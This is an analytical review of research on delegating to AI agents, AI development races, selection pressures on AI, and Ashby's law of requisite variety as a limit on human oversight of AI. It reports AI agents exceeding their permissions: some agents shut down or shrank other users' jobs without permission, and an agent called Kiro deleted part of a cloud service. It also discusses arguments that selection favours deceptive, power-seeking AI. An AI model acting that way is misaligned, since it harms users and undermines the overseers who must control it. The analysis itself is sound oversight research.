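The samples are small. Even with the two delegating treatments pooled, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five if delegation made no difference. In addition, the groups that played for themselves came from an earlier experiment. The pandemic cut short the sessions with programmed agents and mixed groups, according to an earlier version of the study, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021).

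Fernández Domingos and colleagues think that agents helped because they worked as **commitment devices**. A participant who plays in person can get angry at a free-rider and stop paying, or be tempted to stop when the others seem likely to reach the target anyway. A participant who has chosen an agent has to plan the whole game in advance and can't abandon the plan. Fewer people picked the agent that never paid than a model of human play predicted, which fits this account.

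If this is right, the benefit may have little to do with AI. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite earlier bargaining experiments in which people became fairer by the same amount when they simply wrote down in advance what they would do in every situation.

Delegation also had drawbacks. Payoffs varied more between participants, and most of those who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time. In mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people believed that humans had paid more than the agents, although the agents had paid very slightly more.

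### Commitment or fewer mistakes?

*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on mistakes rather than anger or temptation. In its evolutionary game model, people who play for themselves may make a mistake in any round. People who delegate can make mistakes only beforehand, by picking the wrong agent or entering a wrong setting, and the agent then carries out its instructions perfectly. Without mistakes, delegating and playing in person would be identical.

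The simulated population has 100 members, who copy strategies that earn more. Without mistakes, three strategies that reach the target prevail almost all the time: always paying 2, matching what the others pay, and paying more when the others pay less. Mistakes make these strategies less reliable and let paying nothing spread. When people play in person, even rare mistakes have this effect, so the success rate falls faster than it does with agents.

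Choosing a ready-made agent leads to more success than playing in person when the probability of a mistake is below about 45%, and programming an agent does so below about 16%. When members can also choose whether to delegate, most do so at error rates up to about 38% for ready-made agents and about 9% for programmed ones. Delegation spreads here because it benefits the individuals who delegate, which is consistent with the argument about competitive delegation, but at low error rates the group also benefits.

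The comparison depends heavily on using the same error probability for choosing an agent as for making each payment. At 10%, someone who plays ten rounds themselves has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake, while someone who picks a ready-made agent has a 10% chance of picking the wrong one. This isn't necessarily unfair, because the wrong agent may play badly for the whole game, but there is no evidence that the two error rates are equal. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) calls the model a tentative explanation and reviews experiments in which delegating to AI made people more dishonest, particularly when they could get an agent to cheat without explicitly telling it to.

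A larger experiment suggests that both explanations are incomplete. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) recruited 460 people online, in 115 groups of four, for *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*. The target was 80 and the risk of losing everything was 50%. Participants either played the game themselves or programmed an agent to play for them. They then played a second game they hadn't been told about, and those with agents could reprogram them first.

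When players could pay 0, 2 or 4 per round, delegating groups paid in more but did not reach the target more often. In the first game they paid 91.8 on average, which means many of them wasted money by overshooting the target. When players could pay any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of groups playing in person reached the target, and delegating groups succeeded significantly less often (p = 0.001).

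People who delegated still contributed more often, even in the second game, which is consistent with the idea that agents help people stick to a plan instead of free-riding. But this commitment also makes last-minute correction harder. Someone who sees in the last round that the pot is 3 short can pay 3, whereas an agent can do this only if its programmer anticipated the situation.

The change in risk may also matter, because at 50% risk a group that pays nothing has the same expected payoff as one that shares the cost fairly. Missing the target is therefore no longer clearly a mistake.

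### Advisors, coaches and delegates

The agents in those experiments followed a few fixed rules. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) instead gave people a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model they chose partly for its speed. The 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each player knew only their own values for the chips. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the others accepted or declined it.

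Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help. An *advisor* suggested a move that the player could edit or ignore, a *coach* commented on a move the player had drafted, and a *delegate* moved without asking. Players could decline the help on any turn.

The outcome measure was the group's gain from trade as a share of the largest possible gain. An earlier experiment with 72 groups of unaided people had found an average of 0.537. Access to a delegate raised the average by 0.084 (p = 0.033), but this was not statistically significant after correcting for the testing of three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The advisor added 0.006 and the coach 0.026, but neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet 44% of participants preferred the advisor, and only 19% preferred the delegate.

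Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter", meaning that people ignored good suggestions or made them more cautious. Players with an advisor changed about 29% of the offers they requested from it, and only about 31% of players with a coach revised an offer after feedback.

The paper's figures only partly fit this explanation. Accepted offers made with AI help were almost equally numerous in advisor and delegate games, and they created about the same value per trade (3.20 and 3.29). The difference was larger for offers that people made entirely by themselves, which created 2.68 per trade in advisor games and 3.11 in delegate games. Editing the AI's offers can't directly explain this larger difference, because the AI had no part in those offers.

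Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' good offers improved trading for everyone. Players who never used the delegate for proposals did earn 21.6% more than unaided players in the earlier experiment, but the difference was not quite statistically significant even before correction (p = 0.054), and better bargainers may have chosen not to use the delegate. Waiting for the AI took about a sixth of each one-minute turn, leaving players less time to consider an advisor's suggestion. Nobody knew when others were using AI, so people may have trusted offers they would otherwise have doubted.

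### One agent each, or one for everyone?

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports much worse results for separate agents, but it compares them with a different alternative. In its experiments, either each user has their own agent or a single agent, the coordinator, serves all the users. The users exist only as written requests, but each agent has a principal whose wishes may conflict with those of other principals, unlike in simulations where language-model agents share a resource on nobody's behalf.

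The study tests up to five models across 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers need their code merged before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which has to move a routine appointment and rebook the displaced patient. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models when separate agents could message each other. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the third shows the share of urgent cases in which both patients got suitable appointments.

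| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merging code | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did.

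The cars in the earlier example failed because each served its own passenger too single-mindedly. Many of these agents were less rational and never submitted their users' jobs, so they weren't exploiting anyone. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

Some agents from OpenAI and Qwen shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission, several times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a better group result could leave individual users worse off.

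Exchanging messages did not always help the agents. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that couldn't send messages did better than those that could (81.0% against 69.5% on the runs that both completed), perhaps because the shared patient notes already contained much of what they needed. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but in only 47–67% of cases did it have the request in view when it placed the order.

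Fairly simple changes fixed much of this. Groups of four and eight sharing a computing budget did better than the coordinator when an extra agent was told to rank jobs by value. Clearer booking instructions raised separate Opus 5 agents in the clinic to 95.3%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group bookings, and Opus 5 honoured the request in 46% of cases when nothing was changed and 73% when checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages.

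In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, the computing-budget failures look mostly like a lack of collective capability. The scores are measured against the best achievable result, so they already allow for the users' conflicting wishes. The clinic failures are partly a control problem, since many agents offered their own patient a later date or a place on a waiting list even though the patient needed to be seen that day.

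### Can all of these results be true?

These findings can both be true because the experiments have different baselines. The collective-risk and chip-trading experiments compare agents with people acting for themselves, while *Worse Together* compares separate agents with one shared agent. Separate agents could do better than people but worse than a shared agent. An experiment that gave the same task to people, their separate agents and a shared agent could test this, but none of these studies includes all three.

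Outcomes also depend on the kind of agent. A preset agent that pays 2 every round can't skip a turn or miss a message. A language-model agent has to decide when to act, what to read and whose needs are most urgent, which gives it more ways to fail and to recover. Simple rules work well in the collective-risk game because everyone can work out a fair share in advance. The 2025 experiment suggests that simple rules lose this advantage when success depends on small corrections near the end.

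Tasks also differ in how easily one agent can harm another's principal. In the chip game, both sides must consent to a trade, so a player can refuse a bad offer. When agents share a computing budget, each job leaves less for everyone else, whether or not they agree. Most situations that worry Kulveit and colleagues are closer to the shared budget, because a firm doesn't need its rivals' consent to take their customers.

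A shared agent may solve the coordination problem, but it changes who sets the priorities. In the computing-budget scenarios, the study's designers set the value of each job, and the coordinator did well by inferring roughly the same priorities from the users' messages. In a real laboratory, someone would have to choose those priorities or leave the choice to the AI. Users can replace their own agent or do the work themselves if it performs badly, but a user ranked last by a shared agent would have to persuade whoever runs it to change the ranking.

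## Does competition select against those who keep safeguards and people in charge?

If firms without safeguards earn more and others copy them, firms that keep their safeguards on principle become rare, even though none of them has changed its mind. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modeled this process as an evolutionary game about a race to develop AI. The model's safeguards are safety precautions in general, which would include human review of an AI's decisions.

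### A race with a shortcut

Two teams race to complete W development steps. The first to finish wins a prize B, which the teams share if they tie. In each round, a team either plays safe, completing one step and paying c for precautions, or plays unsafe, completing s steps (where s is greater than 1) and paying nothing. The teams also split a market worth b per round in proportion to their speed. A team that always plays unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

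Some teams are always safe and some always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, which means they start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Teams sometimes compare results, and a team that earned f₁ switches to the strategy of a team that earned f₂ with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))).

Teams copy at random when β is zero and almost always copy the better earner when β is large. Occasionally, a team also tries a randomly chosen strategy.

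The main results cover races in which the prize matters far more than revenue along the way (B/W much greater than b), so that b and c drop out. Two safe teams then earn B/2W each per round. Two unsafe teams share the same prize but reach it s times as fast, and each keeps its half with probability 1 − p. An unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If B/2W counts as 1, the payoffs per round are:

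| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe team** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe team** | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

Teams do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 1 > s(1 − p), which rearranges to

p > 1 − 1/s.

To find out which strategy spreads, Han and colleagues ask which is **risk-dominant**, meaning that it earns more on average against a rival equally likely to play either. In a large population, a risk-dominant strategy is more likely to take over from the other than the other is to take over from it. Adding up each row of the table, safe play is risk-dominant when 1 > 3s(1 − p), or

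p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, the two boundaries are at 33% and 78%. The next table gives the payoffs for one level of risk in each region.

| Setback risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.35 | 2.7 | Unsafe play |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Unsafe play |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Safe play |

Unsafe play spreads at 10% and safe play spreads at 90%, and in both cases the teams are better off with the strategy that spreads. Only at 60% does unsafe play spread even though the teams would be better off playing safe. The payoffs there (1.2, 1, 0.6 and 0) are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. This middle region grows with more teams, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. With five teams, its upper boundary rises from 78% to 94%, while its lower boundary stays at 33%.

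"Better off" refers only to the teams. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a setback hurts the rival too, but the boundaries didn't move, because a safe team that is losing the race has almost nothing left to lose. Neither version includes people outside the race. A 10% chance of disaster could be worth taking for two developers but terrible for everybody else, so the advice not to regulate in the low-risk region assumes that the damage affects only the competing teams.

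Safe play also doesn't spread from every starting point, even at 90%. Against an unsafe rival, an unsafe team still earns 0.15 and a safe team earns nothing. If a share x of teams are safe, safe teams earn x on average and unsafe teams earn 0.15(1 + x), so safe teams do better only when they make up more than about 18% of all teams. Below that share, imitation alone drives safety out, and safety recovers only when enough teams happen to experiment with it at the same time. An industry that dropped its safeguards while the risk was low could therefore stay unsafe long after the risk had risen.

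### Sanctions, pledges and unequal rivals

The simplest sanction in the model is a chance that an unsafe team gets caught and loses that round's revenue. When the prize is much larger than that revenue, this sanction has almost no effect, and the probability of being caught appears in neither boundary. To have much effect in that case, a sanction must put the prize at risk too.

If a regulator could confiscate an unsafe team's entire winnings with probability d, the factor 1 − p would become (1 − p)(1 − d). With a setback risk of 60%, safe play would spread once d exceeded 44%, and the teams would gain. With a setback risk of 10%, safe play would spread once d exceeded 75%, but each team's payoff would fall from 1.35 to 1. Whether the policy helps the teams therefore depends on the setback risk, which nobody may be able to measure in advance.

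Detection has a much larger effect when the prize is remote and everyday revenue matters more. With b = 4, c = 1 and a 50% chance of detection per round, safe play spreads at any level of setback risk, even though the teams would earn more by all playing unsafe if that risk were below a third. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking in such races. They find the same reversal without detection because conditionally safe teams succeed, but this result depends on a payoff formula that exempts those teams from setbacks even when they play unsafe from the second round onwards. If they bore the risk like everyone else, the reversal would disappear.

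In later papers, the same research group looks for policies that don't require knowing the risk. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2021) finds that rewarding safe teams can avoid the over-regulation that punishment causes. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022) studies a policy that lets teams choose whether to pledge to be safe and sanctions only those that break their pledge. Teams can decline to sign where speed is good for all of them. Because a pledge can't stop rivals who refuse it, signatories would need to remain free to race against them, or they would lose every time.

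In the basic model, each team is equally likely to meet or copy any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, placed teams in networks where a few have many more connections than the rest. They found that this inequality made the dilemma much milder, and they suggest that a regulator could influence a whole industry through a few prominent firms, which is encouraging if those firms are careful.

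### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the race on people recruited online. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. A safe move advanced the company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

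Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it cost them everything they had earned in the race. The risk was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment, multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe. Players also earned small amounts each round:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

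The boundaries at 33% and 78%, which would put one treatment in each of the three regions, don't apply to this experiment. They assume a prize much larger than the revenue. Here the prize of 100 units over nine rounds is about 11 per round, less than three times the market of 4 from which the table is derived, while in the original model's main example it is 25 times the market. More importantly, two unsafe teams in the original race finish sooner than two safe ones. In the experiment a virtual die determines when the race ends, so two players who both rush get the same half-prize at the same time as two who don't.

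The boundaries have to be recalculated from the experiment's own payoffs. Over nine rounds, two players who are always safe earn 59 each, and two who are always unsafe earn 68(1 − p) each, where p is now the maximum risk. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that the safe pair earns more once p exceeds about 13%. When an always-unsafe player meets an always-safe one, the unsafe player earns 121.6(1 − p) and the safe player earns 5.4. Safe play is therefore risk-dominant when 59 + 5.4 > (121.6 + 68)(1 − p), which holds when p exceeds about 66%. Each treatment still falls in a different region, but the 10% treatment is close to the lower boundary and the 60% treatment is close to the upper one.

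Players can also use conditional strategies, such as playing unsafe once and then copying the rival. Against a rival who always plays safe, this wins by half a step. In a nine-round race, it carries only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% treatment. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium strategy at any of the three risk levels.

Before collecting data, the researchers recorded a prediction that people would play safe more often at 90% than at 60%. But among the 338 participants in the main regressions, the average share of unsafe moves from the second round onwards was 56% in both treatments. People's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict how they played either.

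In the 10% treatment the share was 64%, which differed significantly from the other two treatments in simple comparisons. Fernández Domingos and Han added this treatment after seeing that the first results didn't match their model, so participants were not randomly assigned between it and the others. About 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. In regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics, the difference is no longer significant.

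### The rival's last move

When the main predictions were not supported, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that the odds of a participant playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. This fits the idea that people drop their precautions because others have done so.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In a regression that lets the influences interact, the odds for someone who had just played safe were 1.9 times as high. In the preregistered type of model, which gives each pair its own baseline, they were 1.3 times as high (p = 0.057). Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a habitually unsafe player provokes unsafe replies, so the rival's last move partly reflects the player's own habits.

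Evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, participants who were behind played unsafe more often, but the effect was significant in one specification (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). After a participant's own unsafe move, the estimate changes sign, and those further ahead were more likely to play unsafe again. Randomly choosing players to start half a step behind would test the effect of falling behind much better.

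To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth strategy to the evolutionary model, in which a player starts unsafe and then copies the rival. Many participants had played roughly this way. With strong selection (β = 2), always playing unsafe does best at 10%, the new strategy does best at 60%, and conditional safety does best at 90%.

Conditional safety wins at 90% because a conditionally safe player avoids setbacks by finishing behind an opponent who is always unsafe. The conditionally safe player loses half a step in the first round, then acts unsafely too but never catches up. That player can't win the prize or suffer a setback, and earns 16.6 on average, whereas two players who are always unsafe earn 6.8 each against one another.

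This version of the model predicts almost no unsafe play at 90%, whereas participants chose it 56% of the time. The version that fits best has β = 0.01 and more random experimentation. With β that low, a player who sees someone earning 50 units more copies them only 62% of the time, compared with 50% if earnings had no influence. Without selection, the four strategies would be equally common and half of all moves would be unsafe, because each strategy has a mirror image with safe and unsafe swapped. The observed shares were 56% to 64%. Because the model needs only a small increase from 50% to fit these three numbers, it could fit them even if it were wrong about competition, especially since its designers chose the strategies after seeing the data.

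### Selection among AIs

In the race, selection acts on teams of people. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies it to the AI systems themselves. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for evolution by natural selection:

1. **Variation.** There are many AI systems and they differ.
2. **Retention.** New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt and imitate what already exists.
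3. **Differential fitness.** Some kinds of system get copied and deployed more than others.

Hendrycks adds that competition between companies and between militaries will make selection strong, and that selection will favour systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. He also argues that the mechanisms that make animals kind to one another won't protect us. Animals help their relatives and those who can return the favour, but an AI's closest relatives are other AIs, and people will have less to offer in return once AI outperforms them.

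AI products almost certainly meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but so do many ordinary products. The conditions imply that traits which get a system copied more often will become more common. They don't determine which traits those are, so they can't show whether competition selects against deference to human instructions. Suppose 90% of AI systems are deferential, and these get copied 10% less often than the others. Their share would fall to half after about 21 rounds of copying. If they were copied 10% more often instead, the others' share would shrink toward zero.

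At present people do most of the selecting. Dogs evolved under selection too, and became friendlier because people kept the friendly ones. Similarly, a company that suffers when its AI ignores instructions has good reason to buy an obedient one. The argument is stronger where the harm falls on someone other than the buyer, as when an AI wins contracts by misleading someone else's customers. It is also stronger where buyers can't see the trait and so can't select against it, which makes deception the most worrying of Hendrycks's examples.

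His conclusion also covers more than disempowerment requires, since selection among organisations could reduce people's influence even if every AI stayed obedient.

### Selection among states

States also compete, and they protect their citizens to very different degrees. *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes et al., International Studies Quarterly, 2024) examines how competitive pressure and technology shape states from within. MacInnes presented related work with Allan Dafoe at a workshop in July 2025. The argument, as recorded by Schaeffer (2025) in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, is that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions. If competition is intense enough, a seemingly benign technology can make people worse off by giving an advantage to institutions that limit their welfare.

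Schaeffer could not tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or "clearly wrong". The first two steps of the argument are close to truisms. The conclusion needs one more premise, that institutions which are worse for people also compete better. For much of modern history the opposite may have been true, since healthy and educated citizens make a state richer and stronger.

AI could reverse that if, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, states come to need their people less. Suppose a state spends 10 billion a year on schools and hospitals, and its workers produce 15 billion more as a result. It then has 5 billion more to use in competing with other states. If AI does most of the work and the same spending adds only 2 billion to output, the state falls 8 billion behind a rival that doesn't fund schools and hospitals. This happens even though the schools are no worse, and the government may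 value them as much as before.

Selection among states is slow, however, because states rarely cease to exist. A government that wants to keep its hospitals can tolerate some disadvantage for a long time. The pressure would come mostly from imitation and fear, which are easier to resist than conquest, or from a war in which a small disadvantage decided the outcome.

Liam Patell, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, replied in the next talk. The organisers' *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* calls the talk a direct rebuttal and says Patell found an equilibrium that maintains welfare if there are only two states. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* gives two competing states as one example of the conditions under which such equilibria can emerge. Patell's result is compatible with MacInnes's argument that competition *can* erode welfare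 if it is intense enough. An equilibrium that maintains welfare would refute only the stronger claim that erosion is inevitable.

Neither account gives the payoffs behind Patell's result, but retaliation is one familiar way to get this kind of equilibrium. The yearly payoffs from the insurance firms' table can illustrate this with two states. Each state gets 3 if both protect their citizens and 2 if neither does. If only one stops, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If each state protects its citizens until the other stops, and then stops for good, the first to stop gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year. Neither state therefore benefits from stopping first as long as the rivalry is at least 50% likely to continue from each year to the next.

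When there are only two states, each knows exactly which state to respond to, but when there are twenty, a state that responds to one offender by cutting its own citizens' protection also puts pressure on eighteen others that had done nothing.

Retaliation also has to come before the rival's lead becomes decisive. In the AI race, the conditionally safe team retaliates as soon as its rival plays unsafe, but it still loses the prize because a single round's lead is enough to win. Similarly, if one year of neglecting its citizens gave a state a military lead that its rival could never close, the state would go on to gain more than the 1 it got that year, and the threat of retaliation would no longer protect anyone.

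## How much AI activity can human overseers control?

Even if a firm resists the pressure to drop human oversight, its staff can only respond to so much at once. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, derived a limit that applies to any controller. Researchers now apply it to people who oversee AI, sometimes to argue that unaided oversight is bound to fail.

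### The control loop

A controller needs a goal. It must repeatedly sense what is happening, compare that with the goal, and intervene when necessary. For example, someone who reviews an AI's insurance decisions aims to pay valid claims and refuse false ones. She reads each claim and the AI's decision, compares them with the policy, and then approves, changes or blocks the payment.

Sensing is easy to overrate because AI systems produce so many records. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes two AI agents in one organisation. One has permission to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other has permission to message a trading desk. If information passes from the first agent to the second, the organisation has a serious breach, although neither exceeded its permissions. A log of actions, times and permissions can't show whether this happened, however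 long it is.

Many controllers also detect a problem only after it has begun to do damage. A thermostat responds to an open window only after the room cools. Ashby shows that such a controller can never be perfect, because the steadier it keeps the temperature, the less information it gets about disturbances. This kind of control works well when small errors give warning of large ones. Similarly, an overseer who learns about an AI's mistakes from customers' complaints can't prevent a mistake that is irreversible the first time it happens.

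### Ashby's law

Ashby treats control as a game in which a situation arises, the overseer sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. In this small version, the letters stand for outcomes.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Situation 1** | a | b |
| **Situation 2** | b | a |
| **Situation 3** | c | d |
| **Situation 4** | d | c |

No letter appears twice in a column, so a response never produces the same outcome in two situations. With two responses, the overseer can therefore get the same outcome in at most two situations, so four situations lead to at least two outcomes. The overseer can get *a* in the first two situations and *c* in the others, but can't get *a* in all four. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of situations divided by the number of responses.

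Ashby calls the number of distinct possibilities **variety**. He usually measures it in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number, so the division becomes a subtraction. For situations D, responses R and outcomes E, the general form is

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D),

where H is uncertainty in bits. The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the response when the situation is known. It is zero for an overseer who always treats the same situation in the same way. For such an overseer, the uncertainty left in the outcomes is at least that of the situations minus that of the responses. This is the law of **requisite variety**: a controller needs at least as many distinct effective responses as there are disturbances requiring different ones.

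Suppose an AI agent can create 1,024 equally likely situations, each needing its own response. That is 10 bits of variation, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An overseer with 64 possible responses can control at most 6 bits, so at least 4 bits stay uncontrolled, leaving at least 16 different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the overseer can achieve it in at most 64 of the 1,024 situations, or about 6%.

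An inconsistent overseer leaves more AI activity uncontrolled. If the overseer uses all 64 responses equally often but chooses between two of them by coin toss in every case, one of the 6 bits is noise and at least 5 bits stay uncontrolled.

### When does the bound hold?

The bound depends on different situations needing different responses. If each response worked equally well in 16 situations, 64 responses could be enough for all 1,024. Passive protection has a similar effect. A daily spending limit, for example, caps the damage from many different mistakes without anyone having to identify them. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online explanation of the law, subtracts a further term for such protection.

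The lower bound also depends on how likely each situation is. Suppose 64 of them make up 99% of cases, in equal shares, and the other 960 share the remaining 1%. The uncertainty is then only about 6.1 bits, and the lower bound falls to about 0.1 bits. An overseer with the right 64 responses would handle 99% of cases correctly. But the rare cases may be the most dangerous, and the bound doesn't reflect harm. It measures only how much outcomes vary, so a controller that produced the same disaster every time would leave no uncertainty.

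An overseer with enough responses can still fail, because the responses may be the wrong ones or the overseer may misread the situation. Ashby stresses that the law describes how outcomes can be arranged in a table and does not depend on experiment. No AI system could refute it, but anyone who applies it has to show that the real situation fits such a table.

### Speed

In an exercise by Ashby, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His signallers can bring him 576,000 bits a day, and he can dictate 360,000 bits of orders a day. Even if he knows a good reply to every manoeuvre, he can't learn about them all or send all the replies.

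A human overseer of AI can run out of time because there are too many actions to check or because each check takes too long. Suppose a group of agents makes one payment every second and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check one. A single reviewer can check one payment in thirty, so thirty reviewers could check them all. But if each payment becomes final after 10 seconds, all thirty reviewers will identify the payments to block too late, because adding reviewers doesn't make each check faster.

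The firm could hold every payment until someone has checked it. This restores control but slows payments, so the firm may lose customers to faster rivals.

The number of agents that one person can oversee is the **span of control**. If each agent raises two cases an hour and each case takes three minutes to review, one person can oversee at most ten agents. If the agents work twice as fast, the span falls to five. Even these figures assume that cases arrive evenly and the reviewer never takes a break.

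### What overseers can do and what they will do

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes **intrinsic variety**, which is what a controller can do, from **effective variety**, which is what it will do. Only effective variety counts towards Ashby's law. For example, a heating system may be powerful enough to keep a room warm in a blizzard, but the room will still get cold if the owner has capped the system's output to save fuel.

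In the example with 1,024 situations, suppose the overseer has 64 responses available but uses only two, approve and reject. The overseer's effective variety is then at most 1 bit, and at least 9 bits stay uncontrolled. If workload or incentives lead the overseer to approve everything, all 10 bits stay uncontrolled.

The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to interpret, intervene and override, as Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) note in *The CASE Framework*. Giving an organisation's staff all of these powers contributes nothing to control if nobody uses them.

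### Control at three scales

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Courts receive fake evidence made with AI, and journals receive fake submissions. Each item may be easy to reject, but enough of them can overwhelm the people checking them. AI can also reduce the range of responses an organisation can make, for example when managers wrongly believe AI can replace staff and lay them off, or when the remaining staff lose their expertise.

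AI also gives people new ways to respond to problems. Chin and colleagues cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, which lets researchers do analyses they couldn't do before. Whether AI leaves people with more or less control therefore depends on whether it adds more to their problems or to their ability to deal with them, and Ashby's law can't determine which.

The answer may also differ between a person, an organisation and humanity. If a driver loses control of a truck, the delivery company can send another and keep control of its deliveries. A company could also gain control of its deliveries by using AI to choose every driver's route and breaks, but the drivers would then lose control of their working day.

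Humanity as a whole has no overseer who sees everything and can respond to it. Each firm may control its own agents well while nobody controls what the agents do to one another. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing systems reacted to each other until one book cost over $23 million. The mistake was harmless and either seller could have fixed it, but fixing it might have been much harder with thousands of sellers and no obvious culprit.

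### Does the law make loss of control inevitable?

Telukunta and colleagues argue that the variety of AI agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the agents' number, tools and autonomy, while the variety that human cognition can handle is fixed. They conclude that unaided human oversight fails because of this mathematical limit, not because of poor management.

This doesn't follow from the growth in combinations alone. Suppose a firm has two departments, each with 1,024 possible situations and its own overseer with 64 responses. Together the departments face about a million combinations of situations, but the overseers also have 4,096 combinations of responses. The shortfall is 8 bits, twice the 4-bit shortfall in one department. If the departments don't affect each other, the firm can keep pace by adding overseers in proportion to agents.

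The difficulty grows faster when the right response to one agent depends on what the others are doing. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and overseers who each watch a few agents may miss a problem involving agents watched by different overseers, as with the confidential documents and the trading desk. Competition could also prevent oversight that is mathematically possible, because adding overseers in proportion to the number of agents may cancel much of the saving that made delegation attractive.

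Ashby lists several ways for a controller to cope with a system much larger than itself. The simplest is to lower its standards. For example, a firm needs fewer responses if it decides that late deliveries no longer matter. By lowering their standards, people could satisfy Ashby's law while getting less and less of what they wanted. Other approaches keep the original goal, but each requires people to trust something new.

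**Restricting agents** reduces the number of situations a firm must respond to. If a firm's restrictions rule out 960 of the 1,024 situations, 64 responses may be enough for the rest. Chin and colleagues describe an agent called Kiro that deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud computing service in December 2025, leading to an outage of over 13 hours. An agent without permission to delete things could not have done that. But the firm has to trust that its software enforces the limits and that whoever chose them anticipated dangerous combinations of permitted actions. Restrictions also make agents less useful, since an agent with fewer options can handle fewer of customers' problems.

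**Rules for whole classes of cases** add responses without a human decision each time. Ashby imagines someone who has to raise or lower the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day for a year, which takes 36,500 one-bit decisions. If building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits' worth of choices, the builder gets about 36 times as much control as they put in, because the thermostat gets the remaining information directly from the water. A bank could likewise delay every large payment to a new account until the customer confirms it. The bank then has to trust that the cases covered by the rule are alike in the ways that matter, and will remain so after fraudsters learn the rule.

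**Hierarchies** add more human overseers. If each person can oversee ten others, whether agents or people, then 1,000 agents need 100 overseers, 10 managers and one director. The organisation as a whole then has far more variety than the director, but the director's own variety does not increase. Ashby says that even Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to only one man-power, though he adds that this remains to be tested.

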